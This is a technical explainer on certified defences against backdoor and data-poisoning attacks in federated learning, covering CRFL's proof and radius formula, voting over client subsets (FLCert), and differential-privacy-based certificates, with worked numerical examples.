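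In their experiments, Xie and colleagues set the size of the change to each poisoned example at 0.1, so they knew which certificates applied. A federated server doesn't know this, because it can't inspect the clients' data. It could require cryptographic proofs that updates are short, as in RoFL, but it still wouldn't know how much a client had changed its photographs.

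## How the CRFL certificate is proved and what it covers

CRFL certifies a prediction when the poisoned examples can't have moved the global model far enough to change the vote. The server can calculate from the votes how far the model can move before a different label wins. The proof also needs a limit on how far the poisoned examples moved the model. That distance depends on what the malicious clients did, which the server has to assume.

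### Clipping, noise and a vote

Clients train as they do in federated averaging. After combining their updates, the server shortens the new global model if it is too long and adds random noise to every weight. If $w^t$ is the combined model, the server sends out

$$\tilde w^{\,t} = \frac{w^t}{\max(1,\; \lVert w^t \rVert / \rho_t)} + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2 I)$$

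Here $\lVert w^t \rVert$ is the length of the whole model, treated as one long vector, and $\rho_t$ is the maximum length the server allows. The noise $\epsilon_t$ is a new list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. CRFL caps the length of the global model rather than that of each client's update, so the server needs only the sum of the updates and can still use secure aggregation.

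In the last round the server clips the model and adds noise only to the 1,000 copies of it that vote on each image. Suppose the image is a handwritten digit, 760 copies vote "3", 40 vote "8", and no other digit gets more than 40 votes.

Another 1,000 copies would give slightly different counts, so the server allows a margin of error. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of

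$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2M}}$$

is enough, where $M$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that a bound is wrong. For 1,000 copies and a chance of 0.1%, the margin is about 0.059. The server can then assume that "3" would get at least 70% of the votes if it could poll every possible noisy copy, and that "8" would get at most 10%. If these bounds overlapped, the server would give no label.

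Running 1,000 copies of a small model takes little compute, but if people use the model on their own phones, each phone must do 1,000 times the usual work for every certified prediction.

### How far the poisoned examples can move the model

The proof compares the real training run with its clean counterpart, using the same random choices in both. The two runs have the same global model until the attack round. In that round, the honest clients start from the same weights and data, so they send the same updates in both runs, and only the malicious clients' updates differ.

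In every local step, a malicious client shifts its weights according to the average gradient over a batch of examples. Only the poisoned examples, which make up a share $f$ of the batch, contribute different gradients in the two runs. If a change of size $\lVert \delta \rVert$ to each poisoned example changes its gradient by at most $L \lVert \delta \rVert$, then a single step with learning rate $\eta$ separates the two local models by at most $\eta f L \lVert \delta \rVert$.

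The next step starts from two slightly different models, and the difference could grow as training continues. The proof rules this out by assuming that the loss is convex, meaning its graph is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys. With such a loss, a small enough gradient step on the same data never moves two models further apart. The separations from $\tau$ local steps therefore add up without being magnified.

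The client then enlarges its update by the scale factor $\gamma$, and the server multiplies it by the client's share $s$ of the average. The distance $d$ between the two global models satisfies

$$d \le s\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\, f L\, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

With several malicious clients, their distances add up.

The server's noise now blurs the difference. Each run produces a normal distribution of possible models, and the centres of the two distributions are $d$ apart. The proof compares them by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as samples give better evidence of which distribution they came from. For two normal distributions with the same noise it equals

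$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

In the earlier example with a single weight and noise of 0.1, an attack that moves the weight from 1.3 to 1.4 gives a divergence of 0.5, and one that moves it from 1.0 to 1.4 gives a divergence of 8.

The published bound is more cautious and uses $2d^2/\sigma^2$, the value for a distance of $2d$. The extra factor of 2 in the distance seems unnecessary, because clipping two models to the same maximum norm never moves them further apart. Removing it would double every radius from the published formula.

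### Why later rounds cannot widen the gap

After the attack round, both runs go through the same procedure. The clients train on the same data, and the server averages their updates, clips the result and adds noise. The data processing inequality is the theorem that applying the same procedure to samples from two distributions cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart, since anyone with the original samples could run the procedure themselves. The divergence between the final models is therefore no larger than it was in the attack round.

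This step doesn't need a convex loss. Without convexity, the weights in the two runs may drift apart during later training, but the KL divergence between the two distributions still can't grow.

Noise can even reduce the divergence. Clipping keeps both models within a length of $\rho_t$, so they are never more than $2\rho_t$ apart, and noise on that scale makes their distributions overlap. Each later round multiplies the bound on the divergence by at most

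$$2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. If the limit on the model's length equals the noise, the factor is 0.68, and ten rounds reduce the divergence to about 2% of its original value. If the limit is many times the noise, the factor is almost exactly 1 and the later rounds contribute nothing.

### From similar models to the same label

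Classifying a photograph is also a procedure applied to a noisy model, so by the data processing inequality, the divergence between the two runs' vote shares can't exceed the divergence between their noisy models.

In the example, the server's copies give "3" at least 70% of the votes and "8" at most 10%, which leaves 20% for the other digits. For the clean counterpart to predict "8", its vote shares would have to reach or pass a tie between the two digits. The tie with the smallest divergence from the server's votes, 0.316, gives "3" and "8" about 36% each and the other digits 27%. If the divergence between the models is below 0.316, the clean counterpart can't have reached a tie and must also predict "3".

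In general, with a lower bound $p_A$ on the winner's share and an upper bound $p_B$ on the runner-up's, the smallest divergence that allows a tie is

$$-\ln\left(1 - \big(\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\right)$$

KL divergence simplifies the proof but gives a smaller radius. In the single-weight example, where 97.7% of the copies voted "bird", an exact calculation with the normal distribution gave a safe distance of 0.2. The KL formula gives 0.16 for the same votes. Rose and Oprea combine constraints from several divergences of this family and solve an optimisation problem to find what they jointly allow. Their method also works with Laplace, uniform and discrete noise, while CRFL uses only normal noise.

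### The radius formula

The certified radius is the value of $\lVert \delta \rVert$ at which the bound on the models' divergence reaches the smallest divergence that allows a tie:

$$\text{RAD} = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)\, \sigma_{t^*}^2}{2RL^2 \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{R} (s_i \gamma_i \tau_i \eta_i f_i)^2 \prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T} \big(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1\big)}}$$

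The table defines the symbols and gives their values in the paper's MNIST experiment on handwritten digits, except for the two vote shares, which come from the invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Does the server know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_A$, $p_B$ | Bounds on the vote shares of the winner and runner-up | 0.70 and 0.10 | Yes |
| $\sigma_{t^*}$ | Noise in the attack round | 0.01 | Yes |
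| $\rho_t$ | Limit on the global model's length | 3 in the attack round | Yes |
| $L$ | Greatest effect of a change in an example on its gradient | 4.12 | Yes, for logistic regression |
| $R$ | Number of malicious clients | 1 | No |
| $s_i$ | Malicious client's share of the average | 1/20 | Yes, if all clients count equally |
| $\gamma_i$ | Scale factor | 10 | No |
| $\tau_i$ | Local training steps | 30 | Only if the client follows instructions |
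| $\eta_i$ | Client's learning rate | 0.001 | Only if the client follows instructions |
| $f_i$ | Poisoned share of each batch | 5% | No |
| $t^*$, $T$ | Attack round and last round | – | Only the last round |

Logistic regression computes one weighted sum of the inputs for each class and turns the sums into probabilities. For inputs of length at most 1, the paper uses $L = \sqrt{2 + 2\rho + \rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the limit on the model's length. When $\rho = 3$, $L$ is $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.12.

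### A worked radius

The following results come from putting these values into the formula and are not figures from the paper. Multiplying the malicious client's share, scale factor, steps, learning rate and poisoned share gives

$$\tfrac{1}{20} \times 10 \times 30 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.00075$$

The later rounds contribute a factor of almost exactly 1, so the radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.316 \times 0.01^2}{2 \times 17 \times 0.00075^2}} \approx 1.29$$

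If the malicious client changed each poisoned example by less than 1.29, the clean counterpart also answers "3". Changing one assumption at a time and keeping the same votes gives quite different radii:

| Change to the example | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| None | 1.29 |
| Scale factor of 100 | 0.13 |
| Scale factor of 1 | 12.9 |
| Two malicious clients | 0.64 |
| Every example in each batch poisoned | 0.06 |
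| 40 equally weighted clients | 2.57 |

The server sees 760 votes for "3" in every row. Even if it knows how many clients there are, it can't tell whether the scale factor was 1, 10 or 100, so the same votes are compatible with a radius of 12.9 or 0.13.

More copies would tighten the bounds on the vote shares. If 10,000 copies voted in the same proportions, the radius would rise from 1.29 to 1.59, and if the vote shares were known exactly, it would be 1.77. A unanimous vote among 1,000 copies gives 1.99.

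The size of a change has to include the label, because a false label alters the gradient even when the image stays the same. Logistic regression represents a digit's label as ten numbers, with a 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. Relabelling an image changes two of these numbers by 1, a change of size $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A radius of 1.29 therefore doesn't cover even one relabelled example, although the unanimous vote's radius of 1.99 does.

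The experiments of Xie and colleagues use a change of size 0.1, which is too small to include a relabelling on this scale, so it presumably measures only the change to the inputs. Including the label would raise the size to about 1.42, and many predictions with a radius above 0.1 would then have no certificate against that attack.

### The value of clean rounds after the attack

In principle, every clean round after the attack can increase the radius, because the noise makes the two models harder to tell apart. At the MNIST settings, the limit on the model's norm is about 300 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the factor $2\Phi(300) - 1$ differs from 1 only after more than 19,000 decimal places. Even a million clean rounds would therefore leave the radius at 1.29, and raising the limit in later rounds would push the factor closer to 1.

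More noise would lower the factor, but the noise is added to every weight. A logistic regression for MNIST has 7,850 weights: one for each pairing of 784 pixels with ten digits, plus ten biases. Noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on each weight has a length of about $89\sigma$. The table compares this with a model whose length is at most 3.

| Noise on each weight | Limit divided by noise | Factor per round | Radius gained from ten clean rounds | Total length of the noise |
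|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 1 | None | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.997 | 1.4% | 89 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.68 | 6.7 times as large | 266 |

The server would have to add noise about 30 times as long as the model to gain even 1.4% from ten clean rounds. That much noise would leave the model with practically no information about digits. Lowering the limit on the model's length has the same problem, since the factor depends only on the ratio of the limit to the noise.

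Backdoors often fade under honest training, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed. The proof accounts only for the blurring effect of the noise, not for this fading, so a backdoor might have disappeared long ago while the radius still reflects the round in which it entered.

### Experiments with logistic regression

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL with logistic regression on MNIST, EMNIST (a larger collection of handwriting) and loan records. They varied the noise, the number of malicious clients, the total number of clients and the rule for combining updates.

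The radius in such experiments is calculated from a formula. For a given vote, it halves when the number of equal attackers doubles, and doubles when the number of equally weighted clients doubles. A graph of certified accuracy against the number of clients therefore partly reflects the formula. The experiments do measure how clearly the trained models vote and how often the winning label is correct.

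More noise increases the radius in the formula, but it also makes the noisy copies disagree more, which reduces the radius. In the worked example, doubling the noise from 0.01 to 0.02 would raise the radius from 1.29 to 2.57 if the votes stayed the same. If "3" fell to 550 votes and "8" rose to 150, the radius would be 1.13, smaller than with the original noise. The best noise level depends on the model and the data, and the server needs labelled test images to find it.

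A robust aggregation rule can increase the radius by reducing the malicious client's share of the average. In the example, reducing the share from 1/20 to 1/100 would raise the radius from 1.29 to 6.4. However, the proof treats the shares as fixed, and many robust rules calculate them from the updates. Under such a rule, an attack could also change the honest clients' shares, so the honest contributions would no longer be the same in both runs.

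*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports results for CRFL with and without robust aggregation. RFA, one of the rules it tests, uses an approximate median of the updates. WPCRA is the paper's own method.

| Method | Certified rate, 4 of 10 clients malicious | Certified accuracy, 4 of 10 clients malicious | Certified rate, 3 of 20 clients malicious | Certified accuracy, 3 of 20 clients malicious |
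|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRFL | 93.4% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 68.8% |
| CRFL with RFA | 94.8% | 70.3% | 95.5% | 71.8% |
| Krum | 94.2% | 66.0% | 94.2% | 65.9% |
| WPCRA | 99.8% | 73.1% | 99.7% | 76.1% |

With four malicious clients, about 26% of CRFL's predictions had a certificate and the wrong label. RFA raised certified accuracy by about three points, but Krum did slightly worse than CRFL alone, so a robust aggregation rule doesn't always improve the result. The paper lists some certified radii as negative numbers, which may be logarithms but can't be distances like the 1.29 above.

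### A convex loss

Convexity keeps small differences between two models from growing during the malicious client's local training. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but neural networks don't, so the same gradient step can move two nearby networks further apart.

If the loss isn't convex, the bound could become much weaker, because each local step may multiply the existing gap by up to $1 + \eta\beta$, where $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. By a standard calculation, if $\eta\beta$ is 0.1, the bound on the gap after 30 steps is 5.5 times as large as in the convex case. At the largest learning rate the CRFL proof allows, $\eta\beta$ is 1 and the bound is about 36 million times as large. A real network would probably not reach this worst case, but the certificate must hold even in that case.

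A theorem about models with convex losses, such as logistic regression, is useful because convexity is a common assumption in federated learning theory and logistic regression is a realistic model for data like loan records. But it doesn't extend to the neural networks in most of the backdoor experiments, including those that recognise green cars or complete sentences.

The server can still clip and add noise when it trains a neural network, but the proof doesn't cover the resulting model. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested CRFL on a small convolutional network and a larger ResNet-18. They found that noise strong enough to stop their attack in most rounds reduced the model's main-task accuracy by nearly half.

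Other certificates avoid assumptions about the model but require a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea's method assumes no special properties of the learner or the dataset, but it trains thousands of models. They suggest that using properties such as smoothness with respect to the data might give tighter guarantees. CRFL already uses such a property, the constant $L$, which is partly why it needs only one trained model.

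### A single attack round

The theorem covers attacks in which all the malicious clients submit their poisoned updates in the same round. This assumption fits model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues used to plant backdoors with a single enlarged update, but not edge-case data poisoning through small contributions over hundreds of rounds.

The proof could probably be extended to repeated attacks, because KL divergences from separate rounds add up when the server adds new noise each time. In that case, $k$ equal attacks would divide the radius by $\sqrt{k}$. A data poisoner doesn't enlarge its updates, so its scale factor is 1, and the radius in the worked example is 12.9 after one attack. If an example's inputs are non-negative and have a length of at most 1, the example can't change by more than 2 in total. Poisoning 5% of one client's data in a single round would therefore not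 change this prediction.

After about 40 such rounds, the radius would fall below 2, and after about 80 it would fall below 1.41 and no longer cover any relabelled example. A client that poisoned half of each batch would reduce the radius to 1.29 in one round. These figures assume that the votes stay the same, and they depend on an extension that isn't in the published theorem.

### Assumptions about the attacker

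The server can assume pessimistic values for everything it can't observe, but the radius then shrinks quickly. With two malicious clients, scale factors of 100 and fully poisoned batches, the radius would be about 0.003.

The formula also assumes that a malicious client runs ordinary local training and then scales up the resulting update. An attacker who poisons the model directly may send an update that no realistic number of training steps or share of poisoned examples could produce. CRFL therefore covers data poisoning combined with a scaled-up update, but not model poisoning in general.

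The limit on the global model's length does little to solve this, because an attacker can stay well within it and still move the model much further than the certificate allows. Two models of length at most 3 can be up to 6 apart, while the votes in the example allow a distance of only about 0.008.

Capping the length of each client's update would work better. At the MNIST settings, an honest update can be no longer than about 0.042, which is 30 steps times a learning rate of 0.001 times the largest possible gradient, about 1.41. If the server shortened every longer update to 0.042, one client out of 20 could move the average by at most $2 \times 0.042 / 20$, or about 0.004. The direct bound $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$ then gives a divergence of at most 0.09, well below the 0.316 needed for a tie. The prediction would hold whatever that client did in a single round, and the server would not need to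 know the scale factor or the poisoned share.

If the server capped the size of updates, it could also compare its model with one from ordinary honest training, instead of a clean counterpart that still includes enlarged updates. But under secure aggregation, it would need proofs like those in RoFL to enforce the cap.

### An honest server

The server adds the noise, clips the model and counts the votes, so the certificate is only as trustworthy as the server. A client that received the final model could repeat the vote but couldn't easily check that the server had added the right amount of noise in an earlier round. The radius depends on that noise.

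The server must also keep its noise unpredictable. A malicious client that knew the noise in advance could choose poisoned examples to suit it, and the noise would no longer hide the difference between the two models. An honest server with a faulty random number generator could therefore issue certificates that don't hold.

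## Certificates that count malicious clients or rely on differential privacy

CRFL's certificate assumes a limit on how much the poisoned examples were changed, so the server has to guess how strongly each malicious client attacked. Other certificates assume a limit only on the number of malicious clients, which may falsify all their data, send any update and attack in every round. To get such a certificate, the server can train many models on different sets of clients and take a vote among their predictions, or train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one client can affect the result.

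### Voting among models trained on different clients

Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits one training set among many models, tolerates a certain number of false examples. That helps little in federated learning, where a single malicious client can falsify thousands. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) therefore have the server run a complete federated training separately on each of many random subsets of clients. To classify a photograph, the server takes the label that most of the resulting models predict.

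A malicious client can affect only the models it helped to train. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each model has ten clients. The chance that a random subset contains none of the 20 is

$$\frac{980}{1000} \times \frac{979}{999} \times \cdots \times \frac{971}{991} \approx 0.82$$

About 82% of the models are therefore free of the attack, whatever the malicious clients do. The server can't identify the other 18%, but it can work out the worst case. Suppose 75% of the models label a handwritten digit "3" and 20% label it "8". At worst, the attack switched every contaminated model's vote from "8" to "3". Without the attack, "3" would still have won by about 57% to 38%.

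Each contaminated model can change the lead by two votes, one lost by the winner and one gained by the runner-up. With $n$ clients, $m$ of them malicious, and subsets of $k$, a label with vote share $p_A$ is safe from a runner-up with share $p_B$ if

$$p_A - p_B > 2\left(1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right)$$

The fraction on the right is the share of subsets with no malicious client. The largest $m$ that satisfies the inequality is the number of malicious clients the prediction tolerates. In the example, a prediction with a lead of 55 points tolerates 31 malicious clients.

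The clean counterpart here is the vote the same subsets would have produced if every client had been honest. Cao and colleagues start from that vote and ask how far an attack could change it. A server can instead start from the votes it sees and ask how far the clean vote could differ, because the same subsets are contaminated either way. The proof fixes the random numbers used in each training run, so an uncontaminated subset gives the same model with or without an attack elsewhere. It assumes nothing else about the training method, so it covers federated averaging, Krum or any other rule, with any kind of network. Without further assumptions, the guarantee cannot cover more malicious clients, because for some training method one more would change the answer or cause a tie.

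### Results with random subsets

There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten clients from 1,000, so Cao and colleagues trained 500 models and estimated the vote shares from those. They allowed a 0.1% chance of any error across all 10,000 MNIST test images, or one in ten million per image. With that limit, a label needs about 395 of the 500 votes (79%) to tolerate 20 malicious clients. If the exact vote shares were known, 69% would be enough.

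Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients. It fell to zero at 61 because, under the formula, even a unanimous vote of 500 models tolerates only 60 malicious clients.

A smaller experiment avoided the estimation by training a model on each of the 435 possible pairs of clients. The clients were 30 people, and the models used their smartphone sensor data to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. Certified accuracy reached zero at nine malicious clients, when more than half of the pairs contain at least one of them.

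Larger subsets give each model more data but are more likely to include a malicious client. With 20 malicious clients and subsets of 50, only about 35% of the models would be free of the attack, too few to certify any vote. Uneven data also reduced accuracy somewhat. Certified accuracy with ten malicious clients was 83% when the clients' digits were strongly non-i.i.d.

### Groups that do not overlap

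*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version in which each client belongs to exactly one group. The server assigns clients by applying a fixed formula to their user IDs, which they can't change after registering. One malicious client can then change only one group's vote. If 360 of 500 groups vote "3" and 100 vote "8", the lead is 260 votes, so the prediction stays "3" with up to 130 malicious clients. The server trains a model for every group, so the certificate needs no allowance for sampling error.

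With 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, divided into 500 groups, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81% when the training examples were spread evenly and at most 74% on a non-i.i.d. split. The earlier experiments gave no certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients, mainly because they used subsets of ten clients instead of groups of about two.

Cao and colleagues also tested random subsets of the same size as these groups. The separate groups did better against few attackers, and the random subsets did better against many. But random subsets failed completely when there were few models. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and 20 models, the server could not certify any prediction against even one malicious client. Even if all 20 sampled models vote for the same label, this proves only that the label's true share of the vote across all possible subsets is above about 45%, and a winner needs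 more than half.

*FLCert* also reports that CRFL's certified accuracy is zero with one malicious client. That is correct if the client can change its data without limit, but CRFL certifies robustness only to limited changes, so the comparison tests it outside its assumptions.

The vote is still reliable only if the number of malicious clients stays within a limit, and the server can't check whether it does. At the prices in *Fake or Compromised?*, 100 fake clients would cost about $100, so a certificate that holds against up to 100 malicious clients is more convincing in a federation that verifies its members' identities.

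### What hundreds of models cost

The server has to organise 500 federated trainings instead of one, but each client's workload can still be modest. In the 2021 experiments, a client helped train five models on average, and it would train only one if the groups were separate. On MNIST, a model for a small group also converges in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a single model. Cao and colleagues compared 1,000 rounds that each used a tenth of the clients with 100 rounds that used every member of a group. Both require 100 rounds of work per client, and the groups reached a certified accuracy of 73%, close to their maximum of 74%.

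The extra computation and storage needed to use the model are harder to avoid. Every prediction requires all 500 models, so a phone that works offline must store and run them all. Cao and colleagues consider this practical because models can be compressed and run in parallel. That is plausible for small digit recognisers but much less so for a language model.

Smaller groups also make each model less accurate. In the MNIST experiment, a group of two clients has about 120 images, and without an attack a single global model was more accurate than the vote. Accuracy probably falls most on rare inputs. If 1% of clients have photographs of green taxis, only about 2% of groups of two include one of those clients, and the other groups will outvote them. The vote protects against an edge-case backdoor in the same way, because the models that learned it from a few clients are outvoted.

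Secure aggregation can work within each group if the group uses plain averaging, but a sum of two updates hides the individual updates much less than a sum of thousands does. If one of the two clients works with the server, the server can subtract that client's update from the sum and recover the other. Larger groups would improve privacy but weaken the certificate.

### A limit on what one client can change

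Differential privacy was designed to keep the result of a computation from revealing much about any one participant. At the client level, it limits how much the whole of one client's contribution can change the probability of any outcome of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of client data that differ in one client, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the training process. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible global models,

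$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The $\delta$ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the main limit.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is zero, and honest training would produce a model that labels a certain green car "bird" in 2% of runs. One malicious client can multiply that probability by at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, raising it to 3.3%. For $k$ malicious clients the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so two can raise the probability to at most 5.4%. With ten, the factor is about 148, which puts the limit above 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

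The server enforces the limit in every round by clipping each update's norm to a maximum and adding random noise proportional to that maximum. A useful guarantee requires more noise than the earlier experiments with these defences used. Each round adds to the total $\varepsilon$, but adds less when the server selects only a small random share of the clients.

### From privacy to a prediction

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turn this limit into a certificate. They define the prediction as the label with the highest average confidence over all the models the noisy training might produce. They define the clean prediction the same way, but for training with only honest clients, so the certificate compares two distributions of models instead of two single models.

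Suppose the average confidence is 0.90 for "car" and 0.10 for "bird", again with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$. Changing $k$ clients can divide the first number by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply the second by at most the same factor:

| Clients changed | Lowest confidence in "car" | Highest confidence in "bird" | Must "car" still win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.16 | Yes |
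| 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Not proved |

The prediction therefore tolerates two malicious clients. The definition works equally well in both directions, so the server can start from models that may already be poisoned. For average confidences $F_A$ and $F_B$ in the top two labels, the general result is that the prediction can't change if the number of malicious clients is below

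$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln \frac{F_A (e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta}{F_B (e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta}$$

With $\delta = 0$ this is $\ln(F_A/F_B)/2\varepsilon$, or 2.2 in the example. The theorem covers model poisoning and attacks spread over many rounds, provided the server clips every update and adds the noise. It doesn't need a convex loss, because the proof doesn't require tracking the weights through training.

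### More noise or more confidence

For fixed confidences, a smaller $\varepsilon$ increases the number of malicious clients a prediction tolerates. But the server gets a smaller $\varepsilon$ by adding noise, which makes the model less sure of its answers. The confidences below are invented to show both effects:

| $\varepsilon$ | Confidence in the top two labels | $K$ | Malicious clients tolerated |
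|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 and 0.15 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.4 | 0 |

Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with small neural networks. Their main image experiments had 200 clients and only two classes, either zeros and ones from MNIST or aeroplanes and birds from CIFAR-10. On MNIST, an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.63 gave 97% accuracy without an attack and certified some predictions against about four malicious clients. Even a prediction made with complete confidence could not have been certified against five at that setting, because the $\delta$ of 0.0029 limits $K$ to about 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention about five clients at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4, although they identify 0.63 as the setting that tolerates the most. The best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on tweets from 805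 accounts.

When the clients' data differed more, the models were less confident and the largest certified number of malicious clients fell. With the same $\varepsilon$, clipping the whole update at a fixed length gave the highest number on MNIST, but clipping at the median length gave a higher one on CIFAR-10 and the tweets.

To estimate the average confidence, the experimenters repeated the private federated training 1,000 times. A real server would have to ask its clients for 1,000 complete trainings, and the privacy losses would add up because each training uses their private data again. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, certifying some predictions against four malicious clients with 80% statistical confidence brought the total $\varepsilon$ to 10.15, which corresponds to about 70 trainings. This $\varepsilon$ allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of $e^{10.15}$, more than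 25,000, so hardly any formal privacy remains. The certificate, however, depends only on the $\varepsilon$ of a single training.

A server that trains only one model can still limit the probability that an attack succeeds, as in the green car example, but it can't tell whether an attack on that model succeeded.

The second guarantee in the paper concerns the attacker's loss, which is high when the backdoor works badly. Suppose honestly trained models have an average loss of 2.0 on triggered photographs labeled "bird". With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, two malicious clients can't bring the average below $2.0/e$, or about 0.74. In the experiments, stronger privacy always improved this guarantee, whereas too much noise weakened the certificates for predictions. The bound was close to the loss that real attacks achieved when there were few attackers, but far from it when there were many.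 Computing the bound requires the trigger, so a designer can use it to choose $\varepsilon$, but a server can't use it to examine an unknown backdoor.

### Privacy for single examples

Differential privacy can also protect individual training examples. Each client then adds noise during its own training, and the certificate counts poisoned examples. Xie and colleagues estimate that on MNIST, at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4, this certificate tolerated about 12 poisoned examples. Client-level privacy at the same $\varepsilon$ tolerated about five malicious clients, who together held about 1,250 examples. The two experiments had different numbers of clients, so the comparison is rough.

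This version covers data poisoning only, because it assumes that even malicious clients run the prescribed program and add the noise. A client that controls its own software can leave the noise out. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that cooperating attackers reached an average success rate of 90.3% against six defences in federated learning where each client was supposed to add its own noise.

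That result doesn't contradict the client-level guarantee, because its conditions did not hold. The attackers did not follow the privacy rule, and the server did not enforce a limit on each client's whole contribution. Similarly, an attack by three clients would not contradict a certificate that covers two. The result does show that a system can be differentially private for its honest users and still be open to backdoors.

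### Two frameworks from 2026

Two papers from 2026 improve the underlying mathematics, but both concern central training, where one party holds all the data. CRFL compares the trained model with a clean model on the same photograph, including any coloured square the attacker added. If the attacker's change to the photograph is small enough, the new frameworks can also certify that the trained model's answer matches a clean model's answer to the photograph without the square. This is closer to what a user wants, but it doesn't cover a trigger like green paint, which would change too many pixels.

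*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* replaces the single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ with a curve, the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. If $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winner's share and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the prediction is safe when

$$\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_A - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_B - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1$$

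The first term is the smallest share the winning label could have after an attack. The second is the smallest combined share that all labels except the runner-up could have. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the winning label must still be ahead of the runner-up.

In the car and bird example, this condition tolerates three malicious clients instead of two. Three clients can raise the confidence in "bird" from 0.10 to at most 0.45, and there are only two labels, so "car" must keep at least 0.55. The formula of Xie and colleagues does not use this constraint because it bounds the two labels separately. The new theorem does not depend on whether the attacker changes examples or clients, so a federated version seems feasible, but the paper applies it only to central training.

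A privacy profile also makes it easier to combine different sources of randomness. The paper combines noise on the test image with training by either Deep Partition Aggregation or DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the certificates for DP-SGD improved on those of an earlier method.

Rose and Oprea's framework adds noise to the training images and labels, trains models on random subsets of the examples, and adds noise to the test image. It assumes the attacker can alter examples but not add or delete them. The proof groups the subsets by how many poisoned examples they contain, bounds the divergence for each group, and averages the bounds.

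A simplified case shows how much the subsets help. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, each moved by a distance equal to the standard deviation of the noise, with its label unchanged. By the formula for two normal distributions, each poisoned example contributes a KL divergence of 0.5, so the total for a model trained on all the examples is 10. A random subset of ten contains 0.2 poisoned examples on average, which lowers the bound to 0.1. If the attacker also moves the test image by half the standard deviation, the total rises by 0.125 to 0.225. This is below the 0.316 needed for a tie in the earlier example, with 70% of the votes for "3" and 10% for "8", so that prediction would be safe. The drawback is that each model learns from only ten noisy examples.

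Rose and Oprea do the same calculation with other divergences, which can give tighter results. Several earlier certificates, including those of RAB, are special cases of their method. A federated server can't apply the method directly, because it would have to add noise to examples it never sees. Honest clients could add the noise themselves, but malicious ones could refuse.

Neither framework assumes a convex loss. The main obstacle to using larger networks is the number of models to train. The largest networks tested with the federated certificates were a 20-layer image classifier and a two-layer word-prediction model, both in the *FLCert* experiments. Both are much smaller than current language models.

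### Comparing the certificates

The accuracies in the table aren't comparable across methods, because the attacks and datasets differ. The certificates also cover different threats. A CRFL certificate covers small changes to the poisoned examples, while the client-level certificates cover anything a malicious client does within the rules the server enforces.

| Method | Unit protected | Bound the server must assume | Models tested | Best certified result | Works with secure aggregation? |
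|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRFL | Changes to poisoned examples | Number of attackers, size of changes, scale factor, poisoned share and a single attack round | Logistic regression | 68.8% with 3 of 20 clients malicious, or 71.8% with RFA | Yes, with plain averaging |
| Random subsets, Cao and colleagues | Whole clients | Number of malicious clients | Small neural networks | 88% with 20 of 1,000 malicious | Yes, within each subset |
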